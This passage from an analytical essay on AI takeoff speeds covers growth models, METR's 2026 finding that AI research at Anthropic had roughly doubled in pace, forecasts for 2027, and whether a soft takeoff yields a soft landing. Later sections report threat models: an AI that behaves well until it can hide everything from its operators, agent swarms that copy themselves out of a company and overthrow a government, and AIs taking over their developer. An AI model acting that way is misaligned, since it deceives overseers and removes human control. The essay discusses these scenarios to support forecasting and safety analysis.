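Φ measures the strength of the feedback in the model and works much like r. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the business version and 2.06 for the computer version. The business result is close enough to 1 that modest errors could reverse it. By their approximation, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Φ from about 1 to 1.3.

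Errors of that size are quite possible. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow explosion in the computer version supports their case better, because it shows that weak links can delay an explosion for decades even when the feedback is strong.

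Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute the numbers. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. Past machines took over one kind of task at a time, but a system that could learn nearly any job might remove weak links far faster than the computer industry ever did. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another growth model from the same year in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

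*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that the weak links remaining after 2030 will mostly be things like energy supply, and will include little human labour. Its author accepts that people may go on caring for dementia patients or playing sports, but doubts that such work would hold back industrial expansion. If so, constraints like energy supply would replace the reason Jones and Tonetti give for slow growth.

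A one-off gain can also be very large while it lasts, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out. In the table, perfect automation of 95% of output at σ = 0.3 produces a one-time gain that multiplies total output by 3.6. If that happened over five years, the economy would grow by about 29% a year. Most people would call that a takeoff, even though weak links had limited its size.

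### From invention to everyday use

Even when a machine can do a task, someone has to put it to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. They think each stage has its own speed limit and that the economic effects will take decades.

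Proponents of a soft takeoff cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electric power. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Generative AI may also be spreading more slowly than it seems. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and predate most AI agents that can work for hours without help.

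Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero, which taught itself board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to improve through a similar feedback loop. Each round of driving had to be safe before engineers could attempt a bigger one.

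*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Electric motors could not help redesign factories, but if AI can help firms reorganise and can write the software that connects it to their old systems, adoption might speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that much of a firm's knowledge is not written down, so an AI would have to learn it on the job.

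In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes a more general argument about experiments. Luuk simulates an agent that tests ideas one after another, some of which only become available after earlier discoveries. Intelligence in this model is the probability that the agent picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

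If one idea in ten is useful, an ordinary agent that picks well 10% of the time chooses a useful idea on 19% of its attempts (10% by judgement and 9% by luck). A superintelligent agent that picks well 90% of the time chooses a useful one on 91% of its attempts, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed ninefold, the ratio of 90% to 10%, however rare useful ideas are.

Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for a hard takeoff. When he made the problem easy, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one, because the ordinary agent wasted little effort. When he made three quarters of the ideas useless, the superintelligent agent finished 7.5 times as fast, but this was because the ordinary agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent's own time went from 12 steps to 13. A hard takeoff requires short absolute times as well as a large advantage,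 and intelligence can't shorten the tests.

In Luuk's simulation of physical research, each test takes 100 units of time, and even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units. In the digital case, a test takes one unit and the same agent needs 9.4. It runs about nine tests in both cases, so the total time depends mainly on how long each test takes, which the simulation can't determine. Nine tests would take nine years if each took a year, but nine hours if each took an hour. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model and that digital research is an exception to his argument.

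The limit on what intelligence can achieve also follows largely from Luuk's assumptions. A clever experimenter may design one test that settles ten questions, or run a hundred tests at once, and Luuk's agent can do neither. His result is still useful as a minimum, because some facts about the world are in no existing data and even the fastest thinker has to wait for them.

### If AI improves inside a laboratory first

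The most serious reply to all of these arguments is that slow adoption would not show that the takeoff was slow. A takeoff is a rise in what AI can do, and that could happen inside a laboratory before the economy shows any sign of it, as in the earlier example of an 18-month takeoff.

This reply defeats the argument from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from the use of AI. This makes it an argument that the effects will be slow. It may also hold better for benefits than for harm, since some misuse would not require anyone to redesign a factory first. Jones warns that a chain is easy to damage at a single link, so someone could misuse an AI superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

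Luuk's argument about experiments still holds for biology, robotics and chip manufacturing. It is much weaker for AI software, because the experiments are training runs on computers, many of which take hours or days. A laboratory's AI might therefore become far better than people at most mental work before physical technology has changed much, which is the fast takeoff that Cotra describes.

Weak links in the wider economy don't slow a laboratory down, since it can do AI research without automating kindergartens. But research has essential tasks of its own, which can slow it in the same way. The most important is running experiments on a limited number of chips, which is the compute objection again. We can't infer much from an elasticity of 0.3 for the whole economy about how far clever AI could make up for missing experiments, so the argument holds in principle, but its strength is unknown.

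Part of Hanson's argument still holds. One laboratory could make thousands of small improvements by itself, but it could not easily pay for them alone. Chips and electricity are expensive, and a company that kept its best AI to itself would give up revenue while rivals sold theirs. The longer a takeoff lasts and the more new chips it requires, the harder it would be to keep inside one company. A few months of rapid progress on chips the company already owned would be much easier to hide.

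The continuity argument holds up best, because it is about how people build things and applies inside a laboratory as much as outside. The staff would have an AI that did most of their work before they had one that did all of it. They would probably see a takeoff coming, but they might have little time to act, because a series of small, unsurprising steps can fit into a few months if the first doubling is short enough. If the company said nothing, people outside would get no warning from those steps.

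## What has been measured about the pace of AI research since 2025

The early part of a takeoff may be visible only inside the companies that build AI. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

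### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR concluded in an assessment published on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a program passes its checks. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

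The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one score, which lets people compare models evaluated on different tests. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean hardly anything had changed. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

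The result also depends on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the trend was unchanged except for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. He thinks the scores of internal models rule this out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

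METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". So the acceleration has so far come mostly from people working with AI.

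A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that three of four public measures of AI ability have accelerated since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain all of the later doubling, though another discovery of the same kind might.

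Outsiders can't check METR's judgement about the cause. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the two most important inputs to a forecast of takeoff. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

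METR's estimate and Anthropic's own differ less than they seem to. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

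Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the pace of progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models.

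### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's estimate uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better software had to supply all the extra progress. To double the overall growth rate, software has to advance three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra gets the same range, but widens it to between two and three times because nobody knows exactly how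 large the speedup is or how much of it AI caused.

Software research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If compute stays on its earlier trend, doubling the speed of software research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

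The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so AI has to contribute more and more labour to hold the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months this takes about ten times the labour. She compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

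Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate. This supports her estimate only modestly, because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and her estimate is loose enough to match many different answers.

The most important assumption is how well labour can replace compute. The next table shows how much labour would be needed at several elasticities of substitution, with equal weights on the two inputs and before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

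| Elasticity | Software advances 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Only with unlimited labour | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times the labour | 8.2 times | 14 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 5.8 times |

So Cotra's result depends more on METR's central estimate than on the exact elasticity, provided that the elasticity isn't very low. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give only 2.6 to 3.2 times the labour, far less than ten times. That would still be remarkable for a technology that contributed little to research two years earlier.

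Cotra adds that the process could compound if better AI keeps making researchers faster, and a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it leaves out any limit that might appear as labour becomes abundant while compute remains scarce.

### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, but research also requires judgement about which questions to ask. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November, presents METR's latest tests of public models, including some tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

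In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The reason is probably how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training reinforces those that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, since it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, whose case for slow adoption appears above, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

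A model could therefore become superhuman at every task with a checkable answer while a laboratory still had to wait for its senior staff to decide what to try next. But METR's tests of judgement are new, so nobody yet knows how quickly models are improving on them.

Even coding ability has become difficult to measure. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is how long a task takes humans if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, so the test couldn't measure how much further its ability went.

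METR can add longer tasks, but it needs to know how long each one takes a person. Timing someone on a task that takes a month means paying a skilled engineer for a month, and one person's time is not a very reliable figure. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made progress look faster than it was while models passed through that range. It does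 not account for the recent gains, which are on much longer tasks, but it is a reason not to compare doubling times from different years too closely.

### What a doubling implies for the feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's assessment: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks the evidence for earlier automation is strong, because AI is already speeding up research more than he expected and is also improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating to superintelligence.

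He reasons through the loop by which AI improves itself. Better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn leads to better models. He asks what we can learn about each link from METR's figures.

He now thinks better models increase labour much more than he had thought. Labour at Anthropic seems to have grown enormously while scores rose only about as much as they ordinarily would in two years.

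A shortage of compute would limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Davidson has changed his mind only slightly about this. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour evidently helps, but he had never thought the most extreme version of the compute objection likely. He finds it more plausible that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace, which a doubling can't test. METR expected no serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it is not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the particular bottlenecks.

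Davidson also says that many software improvements may only work in ever larger training runs. METR's figures provide no evidence on this, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout.

Davidson thinks the link from effort to better models looks a little stronger than before, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. People who doubt that AI contributed much to the speedup have to accept that the same human effort produced more progress than before. That would strengthen the feedback loop at this link, which means a higher *r* in the earlier model.

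Davidson mentions another possible explanation for the doubling: hiring or research compute might also have sped up. METR's confidence about *training* compute doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. If Anthropic greatly increased its research compute over the year, the doubling would be weaker evidence for every part of the loop. The public figures are not enough to determine whether it did.

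Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". He also points out that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a researcher is AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

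One group of forecasters estimates from METR's figures that the use of AI has, by itself, made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
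|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
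| Keep only the runs of their own model that reach a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If those are too high, the dates are all too early. The February date also comes from the small minority of runs that produced an outcome to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The date moves later if they also require the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

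The group's forecasts have moved both earlier and later before. Its original scenario had AI taking over AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027 gave a median date of April 2028 for the last milestone, superintelligence, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. By then the forecasters had moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects faster progress than the rest of the group, had a median of late 2029 for AI that could fully take over coding. The AI Futures Project moved that date earlier again in its next update. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

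The milestones differ, so these dates don't form a single series. But they show that a careful group can move its central forecast by two years and then most of the way back within about a year. When progress is accelerating, a small change in the estimated acceleration shifts the forecast date a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat a 2027 arrival as the baseline.

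Christiano's change of view is more striking because he is the best-known proponent of a gradual takeoff. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. He called on laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

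*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the scenario Christiano has in mind. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself outside. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government. Christiano stressed that the timing is highly uncertain. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano also thinks pressing ahead at full speed has a 50% chance of ending disastrously.

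Such a takeoff would be fast by the definition Christiano proposed in 2018 if superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled world output within a year. Output could not complete a four-year doubling by then. His claim that worse versions of AI come before better ones has held up well, since AI has become useful to researchers step by step. He also expected the worse versions to transform the whole economy first, which they would not have time to do in this scenario. But a one-in-three chance is not his central expectation, and the other two thirds leave room for a slower course.

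Others still expect slower progress. In September, Naam (2026) was sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* METR's later assessment partly answers the title's question, since much of the acceleration was in models the public had not seen. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose study of computer chess produced the lowest central estimate of *r* in the earlier table, has kept a more cautious forecast since the assessment.

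Erdil debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But they agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that a serious plan is needed in either case. A compute limit like the one Davidson describes would fit Erdil's forecast well, because research could speed up several times over and full automation could still be years away.

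### What would separate a soft continuation from a hard one

A doubling caused mostly by AI rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5, at which software research can go at most twice as fast, because a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress requires software to advance a little more than twice as fast. If the true speedup is only 1.4-fold, an elasticity of 0.5 is still possible.

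But we can't tell from a doubling whether there is a higher limit, such as the sixteenfold limit at an elasticity of 0.8. The next table compares three scenarios for the coming months and measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the old rate. In the second scenario, compute limits the pace to six times the old rate. In the third, the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress, as it roughly did over the past year.

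| | Pace stays at 2 times the old rate | Pace is 4 times for six months, then 6 times | Pace is 4 times for six months, then 8, 16 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after 6 months | 1 year's worth | 2 | 2 |
| After 9 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| After 12 months | 2 | 5 | No limit |
| Ten years' worth takes | 60 months | 22 months | Less than 12 months |

The five-year case would be a soft takeoff, the 22-month case would be about as short as a soft takeoff can be, and the last case would be a hard takeoff. If METR repeated its assessment in the spring of 2027, it could probably distinguish a fourfold pace from a twofold pace, but not the two faster cases from each other. After nine months, those two cases would still differ by less than the error in METR's present estimate, and the difference would not be obvious until the hard takeoff was almost over.

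Comparing labour with progress might give an earlier answer. If Anthropic's researchers came to work fifty times as fast as they did without AI while the company's compute stayed on its old path, software research should go about seven times as fast at an elasticity of 1, 4.5 times at 0.8 and twice at 0.5. If labour keeps growing but progress doesn't speed up with it, experiments are holding progress back. The comparison requires better evidence about labour than informal staff reports, and unredacted estimates of software progress.

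Tests of models' judgement would show whether people remain the bottleneck in AI research. METR could again ask for new evaluations from each generation of models and record when its researchers first want to use one. If that happens soon, the work left to people is probably shrinking quickly. If models keep failing at this while their coding improves, full automation is further off than coding trends suggest.

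It would also help to know whether other laboratories are accelerating as much, because a shared speedup would make it less likely that a single project leaves the rest behind. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates its compute, and the simplest missing one is how much it used for research in each of the past two years. That figure would show whether its researchers could run far more experiments or mainly got more out of each one.

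## Whether a soft takeoff leads to a soft landing

Vinge feared a hard takeoff partly because it might be "beyond any rational planning". He doubted that banning research would help. He suggested improving human intelligence instead, by linking people more closely to computers and to one another, so that they could keep up as the transition sped up. He admitted this might not slow the transition, but it might let people think about what was happening and keep some control over it.

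Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their brains, so a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive than an enhanced human. Gannis added that he would trust only himself to be enhanced first. Vinge took the worry seriously and proposed encouraging public research on enhancement and letting as many people as possible benefit from it.

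So Vinge's hope depended on what people would do during a soft takeoff as well as on how long it lasted. The full inference from a soft takeoff to a soft landing has four premises:

1. A slower takeoff gives people time to react.
2. Early failures warn them of worse ones.
3. Power stays dispersed, so no single project or country can impose a bad outcome on everyone else.
4. People use the time well.

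### Time to react

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

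If people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same history would happen in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its real pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their imaginary decade is a soft takeoff by the definition used here, since it lasts for years and everyone can see it, but it leaves very little time for some of the most important decisions. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but nobody would want to ski down.

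Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law on AI and another year to set up the agency that enforces it. If it starts when AI can do 20% of jobs, then on Davidson's forecast AI will be able to do all of them by the time the agency opens. In a takeoff lasting three weeks, the parliament would have no chance to respond. A slower takeoff gives people more time, but even a soft one may be too fast for the institutions that have to respond.

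Some tasks also have to be done early, however long the takeoff lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of agreements to share power after AGI arrives. Companies and countries may be willing to sign such an agreement while they don't know who will be ahead, but the eventual leader would have much less reason to sign once it was ahead.

### Warnings that people miss or ignore

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano wrote that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky disputed this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet the US drug regulator kept its leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He added that people do not necessarily see a smaller version of a disaster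 first. For example, nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He also had a reason to think that AI in particular might give poor warnings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would probably get caught if it did anything its operators disliked, so it has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it is sure it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly, even if its ability to hide improves smoothly from 95% to 100%. Until then, its operators would see it behaving well and might conclude that their training had worked.

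This argument applies only to an AI that has aims its operators would reject, understands that they are watching, and can plan around their monitoring. Weaker systems will lack some of those abilities, so their failures should be easier to see. A soft takeoff probably produces real warnings while AI is still clumsy. The warnings become less reliable as AI gets better at working out what its operators can observe, even though people need them most at that stage.

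Years without a disaster could also make people less careful. If each new generation of AI turns out to be harmless, people will take warnings about the next one less seriously because earlier warnings did not come true.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

Even in a soft takeoff, power might not stay dispersed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's comparison with an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it take over the world if it chose to.

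Kokotajlo began his argument with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. From such cases he concluded that, since industrialisation, a technological lead of about 30 years would have been enough for one country to conquer the rest. If progress ran 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

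Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length. A company could keep one without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo didn't expect spying and leaks to speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

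He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects would be like this if each relied entirely on its own discoveries. In practice they also draw on public research, which helps the leader and its rivals alike and so shrinks the leader's advantage in time.

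Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they are one year behind. Public research then speeds everyone up. The rivals now discover 1,000 ideas a year, while the company's stock of secrets grows only to 200, so the rivals could catch up in about ten weeks.

The lead needed to take over the world would also have shrunk, from 30 years to three. The company would therefore have one fifteenth of the lead it needs, up from one thirtieth, but would still be far from a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

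He therefore withdrew the original argument. He still thinks such a lead would be decisive if somebody kept it. He also thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably keep it. The result depends heavily on how much research is public. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that at least one leading company has discoveries it thinks its rivals could use.

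Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of larger ones. He imagines AIs taking over the company that built them, and the company then taking over its government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. Dividing power among several AI companies would do little to prevent this. Still, Kokotajlo's correction is good news for anyone who hopes for a soft takeoff, because the more widely research is shared, the harder it is for one project to dominate.

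### How people could lose control without a takeover

People might also lose control when no project dominates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to seize power.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers earn money by doing other work.

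People keep these systems serving their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or deciding what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep its population educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. The closest exception is a state funded mainly by oil, which tends to be less accountable to its citizens.

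AI could end firms' and countries' dependence on people. A firm that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and countries would face similar pressure from rivals. People would stop training for work they expected machines to take over. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years of the transition could look like a success.

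Governments would change too. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove this limit on rulers' power, and better surveillance could let governments stop protests before they began.

Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have usually died out with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues mention a small early example, Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

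Using one of these systems to correct another shifts the burden onto a system whose own incentives to serve people are weakening. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what they read.

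Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, or even grow richer, but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either outcome could occur even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

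In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and that it has society slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people's reactions will depend on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause mass movements, bans or major conflict before anyone had built it. He calls such a break a *social singularity*.

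The possibility of public resistance is a good reason to doubt that a gradual loss of control to AI would be smooth. It is a much weaker reason to expect a soft landing, since a violent conflict over AI could also do severe harm. Resistance would also have to come early, because strikes work best while employers still need workers. In this scenario, that is when wages may be rising and few people see a reason to strike. By the time the loss of control is obvious, employers may no longer need workers.

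### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

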